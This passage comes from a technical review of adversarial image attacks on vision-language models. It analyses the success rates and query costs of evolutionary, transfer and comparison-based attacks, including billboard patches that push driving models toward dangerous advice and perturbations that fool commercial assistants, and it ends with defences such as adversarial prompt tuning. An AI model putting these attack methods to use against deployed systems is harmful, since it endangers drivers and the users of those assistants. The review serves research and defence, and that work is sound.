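| OFA | 22.4% | 20.4% | 28.6% |
| UnifiedIO-2 | 51.0% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with the original figures, CoEvoAttack does worse than CRAFT on Florence-2 and OFA and slightly better on UnifiedIO-2, even though CRAFT used half the epsilon. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have run CRAFT with other settings or scored the answers differently. The claim that CoEvoAttack is stronger remains doubtful until someone runs both attacks with the same code.

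Their figures for four older attacks match Zhao and colleagues' exactly. Both give an average of 0.308 for an attack whose four success rates average 0.455, which appears to be an error. The older attacks used an epsilon of 16/255, half of CoEvoAttack's. That difference doesn't explain CoEvoAttack's lead, though, because CoEvoAttack still reached 44.1% at 16/255, while the best of the four reached 26.4%.

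The results on OFA and UnifiedIO-2 are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues say they built the adversarial images on Florence-2 and used the other two models to test transfer. If so, the images worked better on UnifiedIO-2 than on the model they were made for, which would be remarkable for a transfer attack. The older attacks seem to have had white-box access to each model, since Zhao and colleagues describe one of them as using features from the attacked model's own encoders. Either CoEvoAttack transfers unusually well, or the paper's description of the experiment is incomplete.

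The introduction describes the all-task success of single-task attacks as "much lower" than CoEvoAttack's. A table in the supplement lists CoEvoAttack's all-task success as 62.3%, but in the main results that figure is the share of images on which *at least three* tasks succeeded. The correct all-task rate is 44.3%, which reduces the lead over the attack on region labels (42.0%) from 20 points to 2.3. If the two rates came from separate samples of 3,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, and a gap of this size could be due to chance. Because both attacks used the same images, an image-by-image comparison would be more precise.

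Successes on different tasks tend to coincide, as expected when all tasks use the same encoder. On Florence-2, CoEvoAttack succeeded on 70.7% of captions, 61.1% of detections, 84.6% of region labels and 62.8% of locations. If these successes were independent, all four would occur together on 23% of images. They occurred together on 44.3%, and the maximum possible is 61.1%, the rate for detection.

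### A larger budget and an odd location score

Lin and colleagues also varied epsilon on Florence-2:

| Epsilon | Caption | Detection | Region label | Location | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| 8/255 | 36.3% | 35.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 26.3% |
| 16/255 | 63.0% | 56.9% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 44.1% |
| 32/255 | 70.7% | 61.1% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 44.3% |
| 64/255 | 73.3% | 60.1% | 88.6% | 58.5% | 41.7% |

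Success on all four tasks at once stops rising at 16/255, which suggests that the default of 32/255 makes the perturbation more visible for almost no benefit. Above 16/255, the attack continues to improve on captions and region labels but gets worse on location. Strong perturbations may distort the object so much that the model no longer draws the box in the right place.

The location score at 4/255 is strange. The perturbation hardly affects the other three tasks, yet the attack succeeds on the location task for 63.6% of images. The paper reports only 0.9% for unaltered images, so the model probably isn't just returning the cat as the nearest match when it has to find a dog in a picture without one.

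That 0.9% is also identical to Zhao and colleagues' figure, so the two teams may have scored location differently. Their results for CRAFT on UnifiedIO-2 also suggest this. Lin and colleagues report 78.2% for location and Zhao and colleagues report 52.5%, although the two papers nearly agree on detection and region labels. Scoring the unaltered pictures with Lin and colleagues' code would show how much of the location success the attack causes.

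### What the mask and each population add

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out what each part contributes. The one for CoEvoAttack on Florence-2 gave these results:

| Version | Caption | Detection | Region label | Location | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.5% | 34.3% | 77.6% | 43.1% | 24.6% |
| PGD with mask | 60.1% | 49.3% | 72.0% | 49.3% | 31.1% |
| Mask and image population | 62.0% | 57.3% | 77.1% | 64.8% | 41.4% |
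| Mask and text population | 60.9% | 56.8% | 71.8% | 70.9% | 44.0% |
| Mask and both populations | 70.7% | 61.1% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 44.3% |
| Both populations, no mask | 79.0% | 53.1% | 80.6% | 52.6% | 38.5% |

The mask raises all-task success by 6.5 points for PGD and 5.8 for the full attack, although a tighter region can never raise the best possible fitness. This is possible because fitness measures the similarity of embeddings, and a perturbation with slightly lower fitness can still succeed on more tasks. Without the mask, the attack can use the background to shift the object's features, which may do little to make a model draw the box for a dog around the cat.

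The mask makes the attacks less effective on captions, by 2.4 points for PGD and 8.3 for the full attack. A caption describes the whole scene, so changing the object's surroundings probably helps make it mention a dog.

Adding the image population to masked PGD raises all-task success from 31.1% to 41.4%. Evolution may not account for all of this gain, because the image search also adds momentum and shrinking steps, which the plain PGD baseline may have lacked. Neither requires a population. *PrivMark* (2026), which perturbs images to protect privacy, uses momentum, normalized gradients and a shrinking step size on a single perturbation.

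The text population contributes more, raising the all-task success rate from 31.1% to 44.0%. With it in place, going from one image perturbation to nine adds 0.3 points, or about nine images out of 3,000. The nine perturbations raise success on captions by 9.8 points and on region labels by 12.8, but lower it on location by 8.1. The gain is slightly larger for fooling any three tasks, where the rate rises from 58.8% to 62.3%.

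Population size makes no clear difference either. Lin and colleagues tried 6, 9, 12 and 15 members for each population while keeping the other at 9, and all-task success stayed between 42.9% and 44.3%. They consider 9 the best balance between diversity and redundancy, but the standard error of each rate is about 0.9 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Does the text search need evolution?

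The text population adds a repulsion term to the loss and evolves the embeddings in that term. The ablation introduces both changes at once, so it can't show which one raises success. The formulas give some reason to think that evolving the embeddings does very little.

Suppose the text embeddings have length one. A variant at distance r from e_s loses r through the second term of the text fitness. It can gain only through the third term, by becoming less similar to the target. Within a distance of 0.05, this similarity can fall by at most about r, so the gain is at most about βr. For any β below about 1, the original embedding e_s therefore has the highest fitness, and a perfect search would return nine copies of it.

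Even an imperfect search can't move a variant far from e_s. At a distance of 0.05, the angle between them is at most 2.9 degrees, and the cosine is at least 0.998. Pushing the object away from nine such variants is therefore almost the same as pushing it away from the word "cat". Embeddings with larger norms would make the angles even smaller.

The likelier cause of the gain is the repulsion itself, but Zhao and colleagues' own ablation complicates this. They tested CRAFT on Florence-2 with three choices of categories to avoid:

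| Features in the loss | None | Source only | All except the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 17.0% | 25.7% | 15.0% |
| Tiles covering the object | 46.0% | 32.8% | 47.1% |

With the object's tiles, repulsion from the source category alone lowered all-task success by 13 points. CRAFT gives this repulsion the same weight as the attraction to the target, while CoEvoAttack gives it a fifth of the attraction's weight. Weak repulsion from "cat" may help and strong repulsion may interfere with the move towards "dog", but nobody has tested this.

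One extra run would largely settle whether the attack needs the text search. It would replace the nine evolved embeddings with the plain source embedding, keep h at 0.2 and change nothing else. If success stayed near 44%, the attacker could drop the search. A second control, with nine random variants that never evolve, would show whether variety matters even if evolution doesn't.

### The theorem about nine starting points

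Lin and colleagues support the image population with a theorem. Suppose a random starting perturbation falls into a good region, where the fitness exceeds some threshold, with probability p. The chance that at least one of K independent starts does so is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

For p = 0.1 and K = 9, this is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns only the starting noise, before any gradient step, selection or crossover. It applies equally to nine independent runs of PGD. A second result, that the best fitness found so far never gets worse, holds for any attack that keeps its best image.

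The increase from 10% to 61% also requires p to be 0.1 for each image. If starts always succeed on one image in ten and never on the others, the average p is still 0.1, but nine starts succeed on the same 10% of images as one start. Real images will fall between these two cases.

Random starts may also be less varied than they look. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) compared an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs for different starting points around an image. The average distance between outputs was 0.38 with uniform noise. It rose to 6.41 when each starting point was moved a few gradient steps to push its output in a random direction. Each of these steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary PGD step. CoEvoAttack uses uniform noise, so the model's outputs for its nine initial members may be nearly the same.

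Selection then reduces whatever variety there is. The attack discards six of the nine perturbations after their first gradient step and replaces them with copies and mixtures of the other three. It repeats this 100 times. The population probably soon consists of closely related perturbations exploring the same region, whereas nine separate PGD runs would stay apart until the end. A start that improves slowly at first will probably be discarded, even if it would have finished best.

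### Restarts as a rival

PGD with several random starts is the obvious alternative to a population, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) ran PGD from three random starts per image on CLIP models and vision transformers, and success rose across all the datasets. But three starts take three times as many gradient steps as one, and a longer single run might have done as well. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) tested another gradient-based attack and found almost the same success with five starts of 100 steps as with one run of 500.

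Restarts could be more useful when the attack has to fool a model on four tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that very long CRAFT runs sometimes lowered all-task success, probably because the perturbation became too specialized for some of the tasks. Several short runs would avoid this.

CoEvoAttack needs a comparison with nine independent runs of 100 steps each, using the same mask, loss and momentum. Choosing the final perturbation from these runs by fitness would isolate the effect of selection, mutation and crossover. An attacker with the model's weights could also test all nine finished images on the four tasks and keep one that fools the model on every task. The theorem's formula would then describe actual successes, with p as the chance that a single finished run works on that image.

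### What does "matched" mean in the timing claim?

Lin and colleagues report that their evolutionary optimizer takes less time per image than a gradient-based one at "matched search budgets", and that the gap widens as the budget grows. They never define the search budget, and they acknowledge in their limitations that the two populations add computation.

The operation count doesn't support a saving over plain PGD. Nine perturbations over 100 generations take 900 gradient steps, or about 2,700 forward passes at three per step. Ranking the updated perturbations can take another 900 passes, for a total of up to 3,600. A single PGD run with 100 steps takes 300, one twelfth of that total.

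The claim could still be true under some definitions. If both methods made 900 updates, the population could finish sooner than a single PGD run by processing nine updates at a time, but it would need at least as much computation. Nine PGD runs could do the same, so the advantage wouldn't come from evolution. The timing might instead compare two ways of searching for the text embeddings, where evaluating a candidate takes very little work.

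Lin and colleagues also present a lightweight variant that trains a small set of added weights, equal to 0.81% of the model's parameters. It is unclear why this would use fewer resources, because the main attack doesn't change the model's weights. They describe its performance as "slightly below" that of the full attack, but success on all four tasks fell from 44.3% to 27.4%, not far above plain PGD.

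### Learned starting points

A poor start can also be replaced with a better one. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called SPARK to produce starting perturbations for gradient-based attacks. SPARK receives the picture to alter, the embeddings of a target picture and the current perturbation, which is random noise at first. It then proposes a change, and the same network repeats this four times:

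$$q^{(k+1)}=q^{(k)}+G\big(x,\,z_t,\,\tanh q^{(k)},\,k\big),\qquad \delta^{(k+1)}=\epsilon\tanh q^{(k+1)}$$

Here G is the network, x the picture, z_t the target's embeddings and q an unrestricted version of the perturbation. As with the lamp settings, tanh enforces the limit, which here is epsilon. Training G used gradients through three open image encoders and 50,400 pairs of ImageNet pictures. G can then produce a starting perturbation for a new picture without gradients, using about as much computation as two steps of the attack that follows.

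Shahgir and colleagues tested the starts with PRAFAttack, a transfer attack that builds its images on the same three encoders. The table gives its average success against six other open models at an epsilon of 16/255:

| Gradient steps | Random start | Learned start |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| 600 | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Starting from a learned perturbation, 50 gradient steps reached 63.4%, which was higher than the result of 300 steps from a random start. The learned perturbation reached 53.4% without any gradient steps.

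The advantage fell from 7.4 points at 300 steps to 3.4 at 600, so much of it comes from succeeding in fewer steps. After Shahgir and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, the difference at 600 steps could be due to chance on two of the six models. These success rates can't be compared with CoEvoAttack's, because an attack here succeeds when a language model rates the altered picture's caption as similar enough to the target picture's.

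SPARK's perturbations were less effective on ImageNet classes it had not seen in training, where success without gradient steps fell to 40.8%. They were still useful starting points, with a gain of 7.8 points after 300 steps. Changing the budget is a bigger obstacle. When Shahgir and colleagues rescaled or clipped the perturbations from 16/255 to 8/255, the attack succeeded on at most 5.3% of pictures, while a network trained for the smaller budget reached 22.1%. Restricting the perturbations to an object's box might lower success in a similar way, so an attack like CoEvoAttack would probably need a network trained with masks.

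Training took as much computation as 230,000 PRAFAttack runs of 300 steps with three encoders. Replacing 300 steps from a random start with 50 from a learned one saves about five sixths of each run, so training saves computation overall only after roughly 280,000 pictures. With a stronger set of five encoders, which needs more computation per run, 100 steps from a learned start did about as well as 300 from a random one, and Shahgir and colleagues put the break-even point at 22,000 pictures. For a few hundred pictures, nine PGD runs each would take far less computation than training.

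## Models that answer only in words: direct queries against transferred gradients

CoEvoAttack and SPARK need the weights of at least one open model, and most of the population searches need class probabilities. A commercial chat assistant gives an attacker neither weights nor class probabilities. It returns only text, from which the attacker must judge whether the altered image came closer to the goal. Alternatively, the attacker can build the image with gradients from open models and query the assistant rarely or never.

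### Turning a sentence into a fitness value

A small change to the pixels usually doesn't affect the model's sentence. In a generation of 300 altered copies, nearly all therefore get the same score, and selection among them is random. When the sentences differ, the cause may be random word sampling rather than the altered pixels.

Attackers can get more information from each answer by measuring how close its meaning is to a target sentence, or by showing the model two altered images and asking it to choose between them. To compare meanings, a text encoder such as CLIP's turns the answer and the target sentence into embeddings, and the search minimizes 1 − s, where s is the cosine similarity of the embeddings. This loss reflects partial success, so it should fall if a driving model still mentions a pedestrian but no longer recommends braking. But the loss also changes when only the wording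 does, so the search may find images that make the model use the target's vocabulary without changing its decision.

### Patches on simulated billboards

In March 2026, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested this fitness in the driving simulator CARLA, in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. They attacked Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that take camera images and give driving advice in words. In one scene, the car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it, and the patch fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter. The target sentence is a recommendation to accelerate because the road is clear. In the other scene, the patch fills a billboard beside a highway, and the target is a right turn that would take the car into a concrete barrier.

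The search used NES, which estimates a gradient from random changes to a single patch. The table gives the share of video frames in which each model recommended the dangerous action:

| Model | Baseline | Crosswalk | Highway | Both scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% |

The attack worked best at 10 to 25 metres and failed beyond 30 metres or closer than 5. Its longest run of successes averaged six to eight frames, taken half a second apart. The paper doesn't state how many drives the rates come from.

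The models' answers sometimes mentioned the danger but still gave the wrong advice. LeapVAD's answers mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2% of the attacked crosswalk frames and recommended the dangerous action in 68.4%, so they did both in at least 16.6% of frames. The 16.6% figure may be too high, because Fernandez and colleagues counted mentions by keyword search, which also picks up answers stating that there is no pedestrian.

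They put the cost at about 6,000 queries per patch: 20 random directions, each tested twice, over 150 iterations. To make the patch work under varying conditions, however, the search also averages each candidate's loss over five random views, with small shifts and changes of brightness and contrast. The model has to answer separately for each view, so the method as described takes

$$20\times2\times5\times150=30{,}000$$

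queries. That is as many as Botocan and colleagues allowed for a search with full access to CLIP's probabilities.

It is also unclear which models the search queried, because the description of the algorithm names only Dolphins. If the search did not query the other two models, their results measure transfer, and the patches worked almost as well on models with different designs. That would be remarkable, but one would also expect it if any large panel of coloured noise confused all three models.

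Fernandez and colleagues report no test of an unoptimized patch. Each search started from random noise, so they could easily have measured that noise's success rate before the first iteration, which would have been the most informative control. Without it, the rise from about 5% to 75% shows the effect of the finished patches but not how much of that effect came from the search.

### Could 20 directions guide 786,432 values?

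The bus-shelter patch has 512 × 512 pixels, or 786,432 colour values, and the billboard patch has twice as many. By the rule that N random directions in d dimensions give an estimate with a cosine of about √(N/d) to the true gradient, a single iteration on the smaller patch gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{786{,}432}}\approx0.005$$

Even if the gradient stayed the same for all 150 iterations, their 3,000 directions would reach only about 0.06.

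The number of relevant variables is probably much smaller. Ten metres from the crosswalk, the patch takes up 5% to 7% of the camera's width, and Dolphins takes images of 336 × 336 pixels as input. If the program resizes the whole frame to that size, the patch covers about 500 to 1,000 pixels, or 1,500 to 3,000 colour values. With that many variables, 20 directions give a cosine of about 0.1, which is enough for steady progress over 150 iterations.

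But the same shrinking weakens the signal. Fernandez and colleagues set the noise strength to 0.1, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 brightness levels. Each pixel the model receives blends several hundred pixels of the patch, so their independent noise averages out to between one and two levels. A change this small usually doesn't change the answer. The two queries for that direction then give the same loss, so the direction adds nothing to the estimate.

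The step size raises a further doubt. If the two losses in a pair typically differ by 0.1, the published settings change each colour value by

$$\frac{0.02\times0.1}{0.1\sqrt{20}}\approx0.0045$$

per iteration. Since the directions are nearly independent, 150 iterations add up to about 0.055, or 14 brightness levels. After blending, the patch that the model sees would differ from the starting noise by less than one level. The estimate is rough, and larger differences in loss or closer views would raise it. Still, it gives a specific reason to suspect that much of the effect came from the noise itself.

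A smaller candidate would make the search more plausible. The attacker could search over a 32 × 32 image and enlarge it to fill the panel, as GenAttack does with its noise. This would leave 3,072 variables, and the changes would survive the shrinking.

### Letting the model compare two images

Asking a model for a number works badly, though it seems simpler than measuring the meaning of its sentences. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Square Attack on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, using its internal scores to guide the search. At each step they also had the model rate its confidence that the object was present, on a scale from 1 to 100. The internal scores changed gradually, but the ratings were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, so a search that relied on them would have had no gradual improvement to follow.

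The model was better at choosing between two versions of the image. When it wrongly preferred the new version, the true difference was small. It more often made the opposite error of rejecting a better version, which wastes a query but doesn't make the image worse.

Zhang and colleagues turned these choices into an attack. It keeps one altered image, proposes a change to a random square as Square Attack does, and lets the attacked model decide which version is less likely to contain the object. They tested it on 57 ImageNet photographs that every model had recognized, with an epsilon of 32/255 and at most 1,000 queries per image. The attack succeeded if the model then denied that the object was there. The table also includes the same search with access to the model's probabilities, and a transfer attack that used gradients from three CLIP models:

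| Model | Search by comparison | Search with probabilities | Transfer alone | Comparison search from transferred image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
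| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | – | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | – | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | – | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | – | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Each photograph accounts for 1.75 percentage points, so small gaps mean little. Zhang and colleagues give the average number of queries only as a range, from 5 to 450, which also covers their attacks on text, so the average for images alone is unknown.

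Access to probabilities raised the success rate by 19 to 88 percentage points on five of the six models that reveal them. Llama-3.2-90B is a puzzling exception, since a choice between two images should contain less information than the probabilities do.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way. Within the Qwen family, the success rate rose with model size, from 5.3% to 47.4%. But when the attack used probabilities, the largest Qwen model was the hardest of the three to fool. The larger models may be better at comparing images, which would help the attacker even if their vision is no weaker. The Claude models don't follow the pattern, since the small Haiku 3.5 was the easiest to fool.

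Qwen2.5-VL-3B served as an accidental control. It always chose the first image, even when Zhang and colleagues swapped the two, so its answers contained no information about the pixels. The attack still succeeded on three photographs (5.3%), which suggests how often it succeeds without useful guidance. A proper control would accept or reject changes at random on every model.

A targeted version of the attack failed on the Qwen and Llama models and worked only on stronger ones. The untargeted version may reward covering the object rather than disguising it. In one published example, the model's stated reason for its choice was a purple square over a fish.

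### Why gradients from other models save queries

A transfer attack builds an image using gradients from open models, called surrogates, and then uses it against another model, called the victim. Transfer alone beat the comparison search on nine of the ten victims, even though it sent them no queries while building the image.

The surrogate doesn't have to be very similar to the victim. Suppose the cosine similarity between their gradients is only 0.1. An attacker with score access would need about 1,500 random directions, or 3,000 queries, to estimate the gradient equally well for a 224 × 224 image. Over 300 steps, that comes to 900,000 queries. An attacker who sees only text would need even more, because many of the queries would not change the answer.

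The surrogate's errors are more harmful than random ones, however, because random errors partly cancel over many steps, while the surrogate's gradient may point in the same wrong direction every time. Further steps then make the image more effective against the surrogate but have no effect on the victim. Queries can correct this because they measure the victim's own responses.

This may be why the comparison search did best when it started from a transferred image. On all ten models, the combination did at least as well as either method alone. The gain over transfer alone ranged from nothing on Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 33 points on Claude Opus 4, where the search fooled the model on 19 more photographs. On GPT-4o mini it added only one. The search only had to adjust an image that was perhaps already close to fooling the model, rather than find a perturbation from scratch. Some of these successes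 may still be luck, since random changes to a nearly successful image will sometimes fool the model.

### A test with equal numbers of queries

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) seems to show a very large advantage for transfer. It compares its own attack, VISTA, with the query variant of AttackVLM, allowing both the same number of queries to the victim. AttackVLM starts from a transferred image and refines it by estimating a gradient from the victim's answers.

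VISTA instead uses its queries to find where changes to the original picture most affect the victim's answers, by covering parts of it with grey squares and asking the victim about each version. It then takes up to 300 gradient steps on eight open surrogate encoders, concentrating the perturbation in those areas.

The attacks had to make the victim describe another picture, with an epsilon of 16/255. The table gives the success rates on 100 pairs of images, together with results from other tests in the paper:

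| Attack | Queries to victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, query variant | 61 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AttackVLM, query variant | About 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| VISTA | 61 | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| VISTA | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| VISTA, guided by a local model | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| M-Attack, transfer only | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |

With 61 queries each, VISTA leads AttackVLM by 59 to 89 points. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy rightly argue that greater access to the victim model doesn't explain this lead, but better use of the queries doesn't explain most of it either. M-Attack, which sends the victim no queries, does about as well as VISTA on GPT-5 and Gemini. The test also doesn't control for the surrogates, since VISTA uses eight encoders and AttackVLM uses one.

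The contribution of the answers is clearer when VISTA's full version runs without guidance on where to place the perturbation. Success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5 and from 85% to 83% on Gemini.

Even on Claude, VISTA could get most of this knowledge without querying the victim. When it instead queried the open model Qwen3-VL, running on the attacker's own computer, it reached 64% on Claude. This is six points below the full version, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 pairs. With 121 queries to Qwen3-VL, the local version did slightly better on all three victims than the version with 61 queries to the victim.

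AttackVLM's poor results are less surprising given its query budget. It makes about 800 queries over eight steps, or about 100 per step. Even if the victim returned exact scores, 100 queries on a 224 × 224 image would give a cosine of at most about 0.026 between the estimated and true gradients. A fairer test of direct queries would start AttackVLM's refinement from an image built on all eight encoders and compare it with VISTA at the same number of queries.

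The success rates depend heavily on how success is judged. A language model rated how closely the victim's description of the altered image matched its description of the target picture, and a rating of at least 0.3 out of 1 counted as success. Human judges agreed with this criterion on 93.7% of 300 outputs. But at a threshold of 0.7, the full version's success rate fell to 45% on GPT-5, 40% on Gemini and 11% on Claude. The attack often makes the victim's description more similar to that of the target without fully matching it.

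Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images through the assistants' ordinary websites, and 92% succeeded. This is higher than the local version's average of 79% in the main test, so they may have selected promising images. The result still shows that these perturbations can survive preprocessing that the attacker neither knows nor controls.

The 121 queries cost $0.15 to $0.21 per image. At the same prices, the 30,000 queries of the few-pixel search on CLIP would cost $38 to $53 per image, which is affordable for a single image but not for a large experiment.

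### M-Attack-V2 and the newest victims

At each step, M-Attack takes new random crops of the altered image and a target picture, then changes the altered image's pixels so that several open encoders give the two crops more similar embeddings. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that M-Attack's successive gradients had a cosine near zero, even when the crops overlapped. One reason is that vision transformers divide their input into a grid of tiles, so a slightly shifted crop puts different pixels into each tile and changes the gradient everywhere.

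Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops per step and adds two pictures that resemble the target. It also carries over gradients from earlier steps and combines encoders with different tile sizes. The cosine between successive gradients rose to about 0.2. The table gives the success rates on 100 pairs of images at an epsilon of 16/255:

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates |
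|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

In a repeat with 1,000 pairs that left out Claude, M-Attack-V2 had lower success rates on the GPT-6 models: 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol and 61% on Luna. M-Attack reached 26% to 32% on the same pairs, so the improvement is real even if chance somewhat raised the first figures. M-Attack-V2's results on Luna also varied between experiments with apparently identical settings, from 76% of images in the main comparison to 58% in two other tests.

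The attack replaces queries with a great deal of computation on the attacker's own hardware. Its 300 steps, ten crops and four encoders require 12,000 gradients, equivalent to about 36,000 forward passes, counting each gradient as three passes. This is more than the 30,000 passes in Botocan and colleagues' search on CLIP. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured 24 seconds per image on one graphics processor, although they used two crops per step instead of ten.

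### When transfer fails

A transfer attack can fail when the attacker's models and the victim use different tile sizes. In one of Zhao, Li and colleagues' tests, images built on two CLIP models with 14-pixel tiles fooled GPT-4o 94% of the time but Claude 3.7 only 6%. With 32-pixel tiles, the rates were 79% and 70%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder can combine several tile sizes, as M-Attack-V2 does, but no combination was best on every victim.

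Small perturbation budgets are another obstacle. At an epsilon of 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on at most 20% of images against the GPT-6 models. VISTA's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 1% at that budget and 5% at 8/255, even though it also used queries. Some of a transferred perturbation works only on the surrogates, and a small budget leaves less room for it.

An attack's success rate can also change abruptly when a developer releases a new model. M-Attack fooled GPT-5 on 98% of images at its low reasoning setting but GPT-6 Astra on only 40%. On Claude the rate rose instead: Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9% on Sonnet 4.6, while Zhao, Li and colleagues measured 85% on Sonnet 5.5. The two teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 76 points. The rise may be because the newer Claude has an image encoder more like the open ones, though this is a guess,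 since Anthropic's encoder is not public. Either way, a low transfer rate on one version is weak evidence that the next will be robust.

### Transferred patches in driving scenes

Transfer also works with a patch, though less well. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) start with the billboard study's goal of making the embedding of the model's answer highly similar to that of a target sentence. Because they can't compute gradients through a closed model, they replace the sentence with a picture of what it describes. They then take 300 gradient steps, using three CLIP encoders, to make the driving scene's embedding resemble the picture's.

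The patch covers about 1% of the image and changes no colour value by more than 16/255. The attack aimed to make the models report a stop sign that wasn't there. In 992 scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes, it succeeded 40.3% of the time with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. The rate on the unaltered scenes was 0%.

These results are lower than the 73.5% to 76.0% in the billboard study, but the two studies differ too much to rank the methods. Guo and colleagues attacked general-purpose models with a faint patch, while Fernandez and colleagues attacked specialized driving models with a patch of any colours. PhysPatch has the better controls. Under the same limits on patch area and strength, AttackVLM's transfer variant succeeded on only 1.7% of scenes with GPT-4o, so altering an area of this size is not enough by itself. Gradient steps also reshape the patch's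 outline, but a fixed square still reached 37.9%, so the reshaping contributed little.

### Has anyone tried a population?

Several of these attacks use terms from evolutionary computation, but none keeps a population from one round to the next:

| Attack | What guides the changes | Evolutionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues' patches | Gradient estimated from answers | Only in the broad sense that includes NES |
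| AttackVLM, query variant | Gradient estimated from answers | No |
| Zhang and colleagues' search | Victim's choice between two images | Mutation and selection, with one candidate |
| VISTA | Surrogate gradients, placed according to answers | No |
| M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 | Surrogate gradients | No |
| PhysPatch | Surrogate gradients | No |

Fernandez and colleagues call the 40 patches in each iteration a population, but the search discards them all after estimating the gradient. None of these studies tested a true population search on a current commercial model. AdvNav comes closest, using ten noise patterns to attack a navigation agent built on GPT-4V, a much older model.

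The comparison method would suit differential evolution well because each child only has to be compared with its parent, and the model's choice between the two images determines which one to keep. A generation of 20 candidates would take 20 queries, so 1,000 queries would allow 50 generations. CMA-ES would be harder to run this way because it needs a ranking of the whole generation. Ranking 20 candidates takes at least 62 comparisons if the model never makes a mistake, and more if it does.

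A useful experiment would start from 20 transferred images, each built with different surrogates or crops, and have the victim choose between parents and children. A fair comparison would be Zhang and colleagues' search, started from the best of the same 20 images and given the same total number of queries. A second control would use all the queries to test further transferred images, with no evolution. GPT-6 Astra, where M-Attack succeeds on 60% of images, would be a better test than a victim like GPT-5, where it already succeeds on more than 90% and none of the three methods would have much room to improve.

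## Defences: training on evolved images and disrupting the search

Developers can train a model on adversarial images so that perturbations do less harm, or make its answers less useful to someone searching for a perturbation. One training method evolves its training images, and several other defences interfere with the repeated queries that population searches need.

### Adversarial training and prompt tuning

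Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct answer on altered images. For each image x with label y, it looks for a perturbation that raises the loss, then changes the trainable parameters P to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_P(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training includes an attack in every training step, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. It also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares a standard CLIP encoder with Sim-CLIP, an adversarially trained one, inside a model that writes text. Under the mildest of three attack settings, Sim-CLIP raised the caption score from 12.9 to 60.7. On unaltered images, it lowered the caption score from 121.3 to 106.8 and the score for questions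 about text in images from 42.9 to 24.9.

Prompt tuning takes less compute because it doesn't change the model's weights. *MoAPT* (2025) explains that it trains a prompt to replace a hand-written one such as "a photo of a dog". The trained prompt is made of vectors rather than words, and some methods also add such vectors to the image encoder. Adversarial prompt tuning trains these vectors on altered images and needs only a few labelled examples per class.

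### ER-APT, step by step

*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses evolution to produce the altered images. Its method, ER-APT, samples several points in a "region", which here means a neighbourhood of possible perturbations, not an area of the picture. Every pixel may change.

The method trains prompts for CLIP ViT-B/32 at an epsilon of 1/255. For each training image, it works as follows:

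1. It makes nine copies of the image and adds random noise within epsilon to each.
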